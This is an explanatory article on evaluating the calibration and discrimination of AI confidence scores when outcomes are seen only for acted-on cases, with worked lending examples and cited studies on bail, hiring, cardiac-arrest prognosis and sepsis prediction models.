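# Judging an AI's confidence scores when outcomes are seen only for the cases acted on

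## Background: confidence scores, calibration and missing outcomes

When a lender uses an AI to score loan applications, it learns whether applicants would repay only for the loans it makes. Doctors who use a risk score to decide on biopsies have a similar problem, because few patients with a low risk score ever have one. People who ask a chatbot for facts mostly find out whether an answer was right only if they use it. All of them have a history of acting on scores, but they know the outcomes only for the cases they acted on. What can they learn from that history about how far to trust the score?

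Often, most of the outcomes are missing. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed the files of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. The bank knows that 169 of those 4,000 defaulted. It doesn't know how the other 5,780 would have turned out, and they are not a random sample, because the bank declined the people it judged most likely to default. Lending Club, an American online lender, received 1,839,397 applications in 2014 and made 223,102 loans, so only about one applicant in eight has an outcome.

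D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When a loan officer had approved an applicant and the AI predicted default, the company could look up whether the applicant had repaid. When the officer had refused an applicant the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no outcome to check. The company therefore couldn't evaluate the additional loans the AI would have made, which were the whole point if the aim was to widen access to credit.

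### Checking a score

A confidence score is the probability an AI assigns to its prediction about a case. For example, a credit model might output 0.70 for "this applicant will repay", or a language model might write that it is 70% sure of an answer. Language models also assign internal probabilities to the words they produce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that these internal probabilities can be reliable when the written scores are not, or the other way round. Anyone who checks a language model's confidence should therefore say which kind they are checking.

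Confidence scores are calibrated when they match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases scored at 70% turn out as predicted. Calibration is a property of a group of cases, so the outcome of a single loan cannot confirm or refute it. A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping to tell cases apart, for example if it scores every case at 70% and is right 70% of the time.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, and suppose a default costs it one and a half times what a repaid loan earns. It breaks even on a loan with a 60% chance of repayment, so it sets its threshold (the score a case must reach to be considered for the action) at 0.60. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, make the general point that thresholds reflect the relative costs of the two possible errors, here lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have paid.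 Applicants who reach 0.60 go to a loan officer, who interviews them and approves some. The results look like this:

| Score | Applicants | Approved | Approved and repaid | Would repay, of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 150 | 135 (90%) | 150 (75%) |
| 0.70 | 300 | 150 | 105 (70%) | 150 (50%) |
| 0.50 | 250 | 0 | none to observe | 75 (30%) |
| 0.30 | 250 | 0 | none to observe | 25 (10%) |
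| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 240 (80%) | 400 (40%) |

The lender has every column except the last. To fill that one in, it would have had to lend to everybody.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts cases into bands by score, takes the gap between the average score and the actual frequency in each band, and averages the gaps, with each band weighted by its share of the cases:

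ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | average score in band b − share of band b that turned out positive |

Here n_b is the number of cases in band b and N is the number of cases overall. The best possible ECE is zero. Among the approved applicants the ECE is zero, because those who scored 0.90 repaid 90% of the time and those who scored 0.70 repaid 70% of the time. Among all 1,000 applicants it is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.19. The scores are too high by 19 percentage points on average, but the lender can't see this in its records because they include repayment outcomes only for approved applicants.

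(The ECE has a weakness of its own, which is that it changes with the choice of bands. For that reason ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, rank language models by the Brier score instead, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which needs no bands.)

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well a score ranks cases that turn out positive above those that do not. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Random scores get 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it, and scores that are far too high can still rank cases well. The AUROC is about 0.77 for all 1,000 of the lender's applicants but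 about 0.66 for the 300 approved, because the approved group excludes the low scorers, most of whom the AI had correctly placed at the bottom. The same partial record that makes this score look better calibrated than it is therefore also understates how well it ranks applicants.

The base rate and the hit rate are also easy to confuse. The base rate is the share of all cases, acted on or not, that would turn out positive, which is 40% here. The hit rate is the share of acted-on cases that turned out well, which is 80%. The lender can easily compute its hit rate, but its base rate also depends on the 700 people it never lent to.

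### The probability observed and the probability wanted

Some notation makes the difficulty exact. Write s for the score. Write D = 1 if the decision maker acts on the case and D = 0 if not, and Y = 1 if the case turns out positive and Y = 0 if it does not. Y is visible only when D = 1. The scores and outcomes of the acted-on cases make up the visible record, and it is all that experience supplies. From it a lender can work out

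P(Y = 1 | s, D = 1),

the chance of repayment among people with score s who got a loan. What it wants is

P(Y = 1 | s),

the same chance among everyone with that score. Calibration means that the second of these equals s, and a good match between s and the first does not establish it.

The distance between the two has a simple form, which Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, derive for systems that rank advertisements. In the notation above,

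P(Y = 1 | s, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | s) + Cov(Y, D | s) / P(D = 1 | s).

The covariance term measures whether, among people with the same score, those who got the loan were also more likely to repay. Of the 200 applicants scored 0.90, the officers approved 75%, and 75% of the whole group would repay. If approval had nothing to do with repayment, 56.25% of the group (0.75 × 0.75) would have been approved and gone on to repay. The actual figure is 135 of 200, or 67.5%. Dividing the difference of 11.25 points by the approval rate gives 15 points, the gap between the true repayment rate of 75% and the 90% in the lender's records.

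Those 15 points arise because the officers have private information, which is anything a human decision maker knows about a case that is in neither the score nor the data. For example, an officer hears in the interview that an applicant's hours are about to be cut, and declines the loan. If the officers had approved people on the score alone, or by lottery, the covariance would be zero and the visible repayment rate would be correct at every score where loans were made. Below 0.60 the formula is undefined, because it divides by P(D = 1 | s), which is zero there.

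This matters once the lender changes how it approves loans. Suppose it takes its record as proof that the scores are calibrated, drops the interviews, and lets the AI approve everyone who scores 0.60 or above. It now makes 500 loans, of which 300 are repaid. At that 60% repayment rate, the lender only breaks even.

Selection can also work against the score. Somani and colleagues at Microsoft could check this because their company labels advertisements as relevant or irrelevant to a search whether or not they are shown. In two regions, the relevance score's ECE was 1.56 and 1.85 percentage points when the model produced it, and 7.84 and 8.09 points after a filtering stage, with no change to the model. The advertisements that survived filtering were less relevant than their scores implied, the reverse of the lender's case. Somani and colleagues conclude that calibration depends on both the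 score and the population it is applied to. A lender has no such labels for the people it declines, so it cannot use this method to find out even the direction of the error.

Collecting more records of the same kind does not help either. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a simple case in which outcomes are visible for a quarter of a population, half of those outcomes are positive, and nothing else distinguishes one case from another. The base rate is 12.5% if every hidden outcome is negative and 87.5% if every hidden outcome is positive. The records would be the same in both cases, however long they were collected. A lender would rule out these extremes, but from general knowledge rather than from the data.

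### How good AI confidence is at present

None of this would matter much if the scores could be taken on faith. They can't, at least not as a class.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving, with a probability for each. After the team removed problems that already had solutions or were badly posed, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 0.617, but the model solved only 9 (10.3%), and the ECE was 0.513. The probabilities were still useful for ranking the problems. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given a probability of 0.75 or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the probabilities to choose which problems to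 start with, but anyone who used them to predict how many the model would solve would badly overestimate the number.

The design probably explains part of that gap, since choosing problems for their high estimates tends to select overestimates. Outcomes are also missing, because the model kept only problems with estimates of 0.50 or above, so nobody knows how it would have done on the others.

On easier work, calibration varies by model and by subject. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several models on reading values off images of charts and tables, with 102 scored answers each. The stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 97.9 out of 100, and 97.1% of its answers were right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged almost the same confidence, 97.8, but only 84.3% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol, but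 its stated confidence averaged only 89.3. A user who sees "98" therefore needs to know which model produced it. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six somewhat older models on medical exam questions and found that average ECE ranged from 0.041 in the best specialty, dermatology, to 0.141 in the worst, social and preventive medicine.

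A model's calibration can also depend on where its patients come from. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioiodine treatment. The model underestimated the risk for the internal test patients, predicting 7.3% on average when the true rate was 15.6%, and overestimated it for patients from elsewhere, predicting 24.1% when the true rate was 14.8%.

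Buyers often can't learn from the documentation how well an AI's confidence scores are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. In medicine, *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI tools that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45 studies. So people rely on their own experience with a score, which is limited to the cases whose outcomes they saw.

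### Where the ideas come from

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, coined the phrase "illusion of validity" for the great confidence people feel in highly fallible judgments. They traced the illusion to judging by resemblance, in which people predict the outcome that looks most like the evidence and feel more confident the closer the match. The term now also fits placing more confidence in a score than its predictive power warrants.

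In one of their experiments, subjects predicted students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. The tests in one pair were highly correlated, and those in the other were uncorrelated. The experimenters told everyone that each test, taken singly, was an equally good predictor. The uncorrelated pair allows better predictions, because highly correlated tests largely repeat the same information. But subjects were more confident with the correlated pair, because the agreement between its tests felt like evidence.

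People who judge by resemblance also give little weight to the base rate. In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky had subjects read short personality sketches and estimate the chance that each described an engineer. They told half the subjects that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The two groups' average estimates were 55% and 50%, although by the rules of probability their odds should have differed more than fivefold. Kahneman and Tversky gave their subjects no feedback on outcomes, so the illusion can arise without a misleading record. A few years later, Einhorn and Hogarth explained how such a record can sustain it.

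Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave the statistical half of this subject its present name in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The problem is that predictions are hard to evaluate when earlier decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. Their main example was bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant, and judges decide partly on information that isn't in the file and that may also bear on whether the defendant returns. They proposed a method called contraction, which uses the differences in leniency between judges to address this. D'Amour calls the problem ubiquitous, and researchers in other fields had already encountered it. In medicine it is called verification bias, and in credit scoring it is treated under the heading of reject inference. For someone trying to learn from the outcomes, it is censored feedback, because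 outcomes arrive only for the cases acted on.

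## Finding out which outcomes are seen, and whether acting changes them

Anyone who wants to judge a score from a partial record needs to know first how the record came about. Three questions, asked in this order, settle most of it:

1. Does the score alone determine which cases get the action?
2. Does a person with private information also have a say?
3. Does the action itself change the outcome?

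Suppose the score alone determines which outcomes are seen, as when a lender's software approves everyone at 0.60 or above and nobody else. The visible repayment rate is then correct at every score where the lender makes loans, and any figure for lower scores has to come from assumptions or new data. A written policy doesn't prove that a lender works this way. The log should show no refusals at or above the threshold and no approvals below it, and any exceptions mean somebody is overriding the score.

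When a person helps decide which cases to act on, the outcome rate seen in those cases can be misleading. If that person used only facts recorded in the data, an analyst can correct the rate by comparing cases that match on those facts. Matching doesn't work when the person also had private information, so the analyst needs another source of evidence, such as differences in leniency between decision makers or a few cases approved at random.

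If the action changes the outcome, each case has two possible outcomes, Y₁ with the action and Y₀ without it. A lender sees Y₁ for approved applicants and nothing for the rest. A hospital sees Y₁ for the patients it treats and Y₀ for those it doesn't, so its records look complete even though one of the two outcomes is missing for every patient. Comparing scores with the recorded outcomes mixes up the accuracy of the scores with the effects of treatment. The analyst has to decide which outcome the scores were meant to predict before checking their accuracy.

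### Five settings

| Setting | Outcomes seen | Outcomes missing | Who decided | Does acting change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Repayment by approved applicants | Whether declined applicants would have repaid | Score threshold, then a loan officer | The size and interest rate of the loan can |
| Pretrial release | Whether released defendants return to court | What detained defendants would have done | A judge, sometimes with a score | Detention rules the outcome out, and release conditions can affect it |
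| Testing and biopsy | Results for tested patients | Disease in untested patients, unless it shows later | Doctor and patient, sometimes with a score | The test doesn't, but treatment after it changes later outcomes |
| Hiring | Offers and hires among interviewed applicants | How applicants without an interview would have done | A recruiter, sometimes with a score | It can, if interviewers see the score |
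| AI assistants | Errors that surface in answers people use | Whether discarded answers were right | The user | Not for facts, but it can for forecasts and advice |

For loans, the action's effect on the outcome causes few problems. A credit score predicts whether someone will repay if they get a loan, so only Y₁ matters. People who are trusted may try harder to deserve it, as Knowles and colleagues suggest of trust in general, but Y₁ would include that effect. The lender does need to check that its past loans had the same terms as the loans it now plans to make.

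Pretrial release has the same structure. A court database may list a detained defendant as having no failures to appear, but only because the defendant was in jail. That entry should be blank, because an analyst who counts it as a good outcome will make the score look wrong about the people it rated as risky.

Whether a biopsy can change the outcome depends on how the hospital defines it. Taking a sample doesn't change whether a tumour is present that day, but it can change whether the patient is alive in five years, because a positive result leads to treatment. Judging a score for "has cancer now" therefore means accounting for missing outcomes, while judging a score for "will die of cancer" also means accounting for the effects of treatment. Following up untested patients can supply some of the missing diagnoses, because some of these patients later develop symptoms and are diagnosed.

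A human decision maker doesn't always have useful private information. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studied applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm finds out whether an applicant would get and accept an offer only if a recruiter grants a first interview. The recruiters worked from largely the same résumés as the researchers and didn't interact with applicants before choosing. The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If the strict recruiters had been using good private information, the applicants they chose should have done better than those chosen by lenient recruiters. They did no better, which suggests that the recruiters had little useful private information.

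Hiring also has several stages, each with its own missing outcomes. The firm had job performance ratings for only a small subset of the people it hired, so a score that predicts who gets hired may still provide little information about who does the job well. The firm also decides who gets hired, so if interviewers can see a high score, it may help bring about the offer it predicted.

Even when someone uses an AI assistant's answer, they often don't find out whether it was right. A wrong date in a memo, for example, may go unnoticed. Users also tend to discard answers that look wrong to them, so if they know the subject, the answers they use will be more accurate than the answers they get. They can still look up whether a discarded answer was right, whereas a lender can't look up whether a refused loan would have been repaid, so the outcomes of discarded answers are the easiest missing outcomes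 to recover. Using an answer can't change a fact, but it can change how a forecast turns out. If an assistant gives a business plan a 20% chance of success and the owner drops the plan, nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

A self-fulfilling prediction leads to an action that helps bring about the predicted outcome. Care after cardiac arrest shows how this happens. Many patients are still in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and the doctors have to judge whether the brain will recover.

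1. The doctors conclude, from tests, experience or a score, that recovery is very unlikely.
2. Because of that prognosis, they and the family withdraw life support.
3. The patient dies.
4. The death matches the prognosis, so the prognosis counts as correct.
5. The doctors become more confident in the signs they relied on, and a model trained on the hospital's records learns that those signs precede death.

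*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates "transformative" cases, in which the prediction changed the outcome, from "operative" ones, in which the patient would have died anyway and the prediction changed only how they died. Patients who could have recovered die only in the transformative cases, but the record looks the same for both kinds, so doctors can't tell them apart and can't learn from either.

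Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, examined how much of one American centre's record has this problem. Of 2,391 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome, either brain death or discharge while still unresponsive. The remaining 1,431 died without anyone knowing whether they could have recovered. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, and the team counted their potential for recovery as unknown because doctors may have held back some treatments. The share of all patients who could have recovered therefore lies between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have, and 86%, if all of them could have.

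The timing gives some reason for concern. A quarter of the withdrawals for neurological prognosis came within about 37 hours of the arrest, while half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake.

To get beyond those bounds, 38 specialists reviewed the 1,431 cases in small groups, and each estimated the patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. In 913 cases (64%), at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more. That figure is easy to over-read, because 1% is a low threshold and one specialist's estimate was enough to count a case. At least one specialist put the chance at 10% or more in only 203 cases (14%), and the median estimate was below 1%. The specialists also knew that these patients had died, and had learned from records with the same flaw. As a check, Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and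 every specialist's estimate for them was above 25%. The specialists could therefore recognise patients who recover under ordinary care, but their accuracy for patients who looked worse is unknown.

Other evidence suggests that some poor prognoses are right. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still comatose after three days, and their doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. The team counted how many of four standard markers (reflexes, brain waves, the brain's response to nerve stimulation, and a blood protein) were unfavourable. None of the 16 patients with two or more unfavourable markers at the last test within 14 days had a good outcome.

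Zero out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in five. But Goetze and colleagues point to larger Korean and Italian cohorts that also had no false positives for pairs of markers, and in which life support was rarely or never withdrawn. We also can't infer much from the result about earlier or less certain prognoses. Five of the 18 patients with one unfavourable marker in the first week went on to have a good outcome. Most patients with poor outcomes never had two unfavourable markers, so doctors had to judge them on weaker evidence.

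When a fixed score cutoff decides who gets treated, each update can reinforce the model's low predictions. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A model trained on past patients predicts 9% survival for a group with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital denies ECMO to anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%. Without it, the patients die. The next version of the model, trained on those deaths, predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some patients in this group, but the hospital can't find out because it no longer gives them ECMO.

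*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This weakens the loop, but Elmer and colleagues warn that leaving out patients after doctors withdrew their life support makes the remaining group unrepresentative, because doctors withdrew it from those patients for their poor prospects.

### How a harmful rule can look accurate

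In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues worked out conditions under which a prediction model harms patients while its measured discrimination stays the same or improves. Their example is a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because their prognosis is better. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

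In an invented example, radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but raises survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing ones.

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors when all got radiotherapy | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40% | 40 | 20 (untreated) |
| AUROC | | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

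Twenty more patients die, but the AUROC goes up because the two groups' survival rates have moved further apart. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved.

The proof assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the model adds a feature with two values, that the new rule treats only patients above a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment doesn't make the predicted event less likely in either group, the AUROC cannot fall, however well or badly the model discriminated beforehand. Patients are harmed when the new rule withdraws a treatment that helped them or introduces one that hurts them.

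AUROC can also rise when the model has helped patients. If the hospital had treated nobody before, and the new rule gave an effective treatment to the patients with the better prognosis, their survival would improve and the gap between the groups would again widen. Interpreting a rise in AUROC therefore requires knowing what the hospital did before it had the model.

Calibration is better at revealing that something has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for the same setup, that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated only if, in each group, either treatment didn't change or the change didn't affect outcomes. In the table, patients with fast-growing tumours now survive 20% of the time against a prediction of 40%, which should prompt somebody to ask why. But if the hospital simply updates the prediction to 20%, it removes the warning. The updated model would be perfectly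 calibrated on the new records, with an AUROC of 0.71, while the patients who needed radiotherapy would still not be getting it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. That conclusion doesn't apply to lending or biopsies, where the action mainly reveals an outcome, and a score that stays calibrated can be very useful for choosing cases. Their evidence is proofs and simulations, with no patient data. The simulations produced harmful rules with AUROC gains above 0.1 without assuming extreme treatment effects, but they don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

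### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

A prediction can also be self-defeating, when it leads people to prevent the event it predicted. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a risk of 70%, and 70 of them would have deteriorated without treatment. If treatment prevents half of those cases, the hospital sees only 35, and the model appears to overstate the risk twofold. More effective treatment would make the model look even less accurate, and the hospital may switch off a warning that was helping its patients.

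Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow the warnings, since apparent errors combined with high adherence could be a sign of success. The same pattern could also mean that the model overestimates risk. If only 35 of the 100 patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and the treatment did nothing, the record would be identical. To tell the two apart, the hospital needs to compare these patients with similar patients whose doctors didn't get the warning, ideally in a trial that randomises wards or hospitals.

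### Scores that follow the doctors' decisions

All of this assumes that the score came before the action. In practice the action can come first, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They studied the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a score that is built into widely used American hospital record software and updates every 20 minutes. For 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, they evaluated the highest score in each stay up to each of three cut-off times.

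| Scores counted | AUROC | Flagged stays with sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The orders were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, and in 85% of the sepsis cases at least one came before the patient met the criteria. Before any such order, the score ranked patients no better than chance, and a flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other. Kamran and colleagues think one reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion raised the score. Having less data early in a stay also contributed. A simple model that ignored doctors' orders also ranked patients less well, but its drop was smaller, from 0.60 to 0.51.

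It seems unlikely that the figures are low mainly because warnings prevented the sepsis they predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise that possibility for an earlier evaluation of this model, but according to Kamran and colleagues, that evaluation left out the stays in which the score could have triggered alerts, and still got similar results.

These figures are now dated, because Epic released a second version in November 2022, which it trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. It found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, much higher than in most evaluations of the first version, but also many false alarms. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the second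 version's inputs still include the medication that patients receive, so a hospital should repeat the check with scores from before treatment.

A score may come too late to help even if it comes before the patient meets a standard definition of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before that point.

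### Drawing a table of seen and unseen outcomes

The lender can put its answers to the three questions into a small table:

| Group | Applicants | What settled the decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.60 or above, approved | 300 | Officer | 240 repaid, 60 defaulted |
| Scored 0.60 or above, declined | 200 | Officer | Unseen |
| Scored below 0.60 | 500 | Score alone | Unseen |

The two unseen groups are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Officers approved some applicants with the same scores as the 200, so the lender has some loans to compare the 200 with. It has no comparable loans for the 500.

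The same kind of table works in the other settings, with these steps:

- **List every case that got a score**, including those nobody acted on. If the system deletes their scores, change that first.
- **Define the outcome and its deadline**, for example "repays in full within three years". Write down whether the score is meant to predict the outcome with the action, without it, or under usual practice.
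- **Use the score as it stood before the decision**, and before any test or treatment that already reflected somebody's suspicion.
- **Split the cases by score band and by what settled the decision**: the score, a person, or both. Look for overrides in the log.
- **Note what the decision makers knew that the data lack**, and whether they could see the score.
- **Leave unseen outcomes blank.** A declined applicant is not a default, and a detained defendant is not a successful release.
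- **Mark outcomes that the decision may have caused or prevented**, such as a death after withdrawal of life support or a crisis that never came after a warning. Keep them out of the calibration figures until there is a comparison group.
- **Put the number of unseen cases beside every rate.** The lender's 80% hit rate comes from 300 applicants, with 700 outcomes unseen.

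## How a badly calibrated score can build up a good record

The lender in the tables so far uses both a score threshold and loan officers, so it is hard to tell which of the two keeps an error out of the record. A second lender approves on the score alone. It also gets 1,000 applications, which its AI sorts into four bands. It lends to everyone scored 0.70 or 0.90 and to nobody else.

| Score | Applicants | Decision | Would repay | Actual rate minus score |
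|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | Approved | 360 (90%) | 0 |
| 0.70 | 200 | Approved | 140 (70%) | 0 |
| 0.40 | 200 | Rejected | 130 (65%) | +25 points |
| 0.10 | 200 | Rejected | 110 (55%) | +45 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 approved | 740 (74%) | |

### Errors among the people a lender rejects

This lender sees outcomes only for the first two rows. Of its 600 borrowers, 500 repay (83%), and the repayment rate matches the score in both bands, so the ECE in the visible record is zero. The scores predicted that 100 of the 400 rejected applicants would repay, but 240 would have. Over all 1,000 applicants, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.14.

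The repayment rates at scores of 0.90 and 0.70 are the true ones, because the score alone decides who gets a loan. The lender goes wrong only if it treats them as evidence about scores of 0.40 and 0.10. Its records are consistent with any ECE from 0 to 0.30. The ECE would be 0 if the rejected applicants would have repaid exactly as often as predicted, and 0.30 if all of them would have repaid.

How much a calibration error costs the lender depends on which score band it affects. Suppose this lender also breaks even at a 60% repayment rate, with each repaid loan earning 1 and each default losing 1.5. Its 600 loans earn 500 − 150 = 350. Lending to the 0.40 band would have earned another 130 − 105 = 25, although the scores predicted a loss of 100. Lending to the 0.10 band would have lost 25. The 25-point error in the 0.40 band therefore cost the lender a modest profit, while the 45-point error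 in the 0.10 band, the largest in the table, cost it nothing. Applicants may see it differently, since the lender turned away 240 people who would have repaid.

A lender that approves loans by score sees only some of its scoring errors. If a risky group's score is too high and puts it over the threshold, the group's defaults reveal the error, and the lender corrects it over time. But when a creditworthy group is kept under the threshold by a score that is too low, the lender has no repayment data from that group to reveal the error, which can last as long as the threshold does.

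Rejected applicants in real lending are often much worse risks than the ones in this example. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of the loans Monedo approved in the ordinary way, 39% went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of those approved at random. Monedo had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If both groups came from the same population, between 73% and 84% of loans to the applicants it rejected would have gone bad. Its screening clearly picked out better borrowers, but 39% would have been far too low an estimate of the risk of lending to applicants in general.

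In the same work, Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that approved applicants by score, retrained its model on the resulting loans, and repeated this for 500 rounds. They then tested what share of the loans the model would approve would go bad. The share was about 1.4% when they tested the model on previously accepted applicants, but about 21% when they tested it on a representative sample of applicants.

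One likely reason the gap is so large, even though the score alone decided who was accepted, is that the test on accepted applicants selects twice. In the running example, the lender accepts the highest-scoring 60% of applicants, and 83% of them repay. An analyst who tried to estimate that rate from the visible record alone would take the highest-scoring 60% of the 600 borrowers, which is 360 people who all scored 0.90, and would report 90%.

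### What a worthless score earns when most people repay

The next example has the same bands and threshold, but the score is worthless because every applicant has a 74% chance of repaying, whatever their score.

| Score | Loans | Repaid, original score | Repaid, worthless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 360 (90%) | 296 (74%) |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 148 (74%) |
| Total | 600 | 500 (83%) | 444 (74%) |

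The worthless score still produces 444 good loans and a profit of 444 − 234 = 210. About three in four of the loans work out, which is just the base rate, but a manager who remembers that record sees no reason to complain. The lender would have earned 350 by ignoring the score and lending to everybody, so the score costs it 140 in profit from loans it never made.

Checking each score band separately exposes the problem. People scored 0.90 repay 16 points less often than the AI predicted, and no more often than people scored 0.70. Among approved applicants, the ECE is 0.12 and the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. With 400 loans in the top band, a 16-point gap is far too large to be bad luck. With ten loans, the lender would expect nine repayments and get seven or eight, a gap that would be easy to miss.

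A count of successes can't show that a score is worthless, because the count rises with every batch of loans even if the score contributes nothing. The hit rate is informative only when compared with the success rate of the whole group. Teaching slides from the University of Oklahoma make this comparison for 250 people whose later results are all known. Of those selected on an SAT score, 78.7% succeeded, compared with 51.2% of the whole group, so the slides attribute the difference of 27.5 points to the test. The same subtraction gives about 9 points for the original credit score (83% less 74%) and zero for the worthless one. But the lender can't do this subtraction, because it doesn't know the 74%.

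The band check doesn't help if every approved applicant has the same score. If the AI had scored them all at 0.74, the visible record would be perfectly calibrated, but the score would still be worthless. The lender would have no lower-scored borrowers to compare them with, so it couldn't tell whether the people it turned away were any worse.

### When a loan officer's judgment makes the score look right

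Checking the scores band by band relies on the approved applicants being typical of their band. They aren't if a loan officer uses private information to choose which applicants in the band to approve.

Suppose the AI scores 200 applicants at 0.85. Their true repayment rate is 70%, so the AI is overconfident by 15 points. An officer interviews all 200 and approves the 100 who look sound.

| After the interview | Applicants | Would repay | Outcome |
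|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sound, approved | 100 | 85 (85%) | Seen |
| Doesn't, declined | 100 | 55 (55%) | Unseen |
| Whole band | 200 | 140 (70%) | |

The AI gave the loans an 85% chance of repayment, and 85% were repaid. The score will still look right if the lender recomputes the ECE with different bands, plots the rates, or waits for ten times as many loans, because the data include only loans the officer approved.

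The score's overconfidence shows once the lender stops using the officer. Suppose this lender, like the first, drops the interviews and approves all 200. It expects 30 defaults and gets 60. In the units used above, its profit on this band was 85 − 22.5 = 62.5. It expects to double that by making twice as many loans, but the profit drops to 140 − 90 = 50. A more skilled officer hides more of the score's error. An officer whose interviews were useless would have approved 100 people who repaid at 70%, and the band check would have caught the overconfidence at once.

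The officer's skill exactly cancels the AI's error, as one would expect if the lender trained the AI on its own past loans. Those borrowers had all passed an interview, and people like these had repaid 85% of the time, so the AI learned 85%. The lender is now using a figure that is right for applicants an officer has approved to score applicants no officer has seen.

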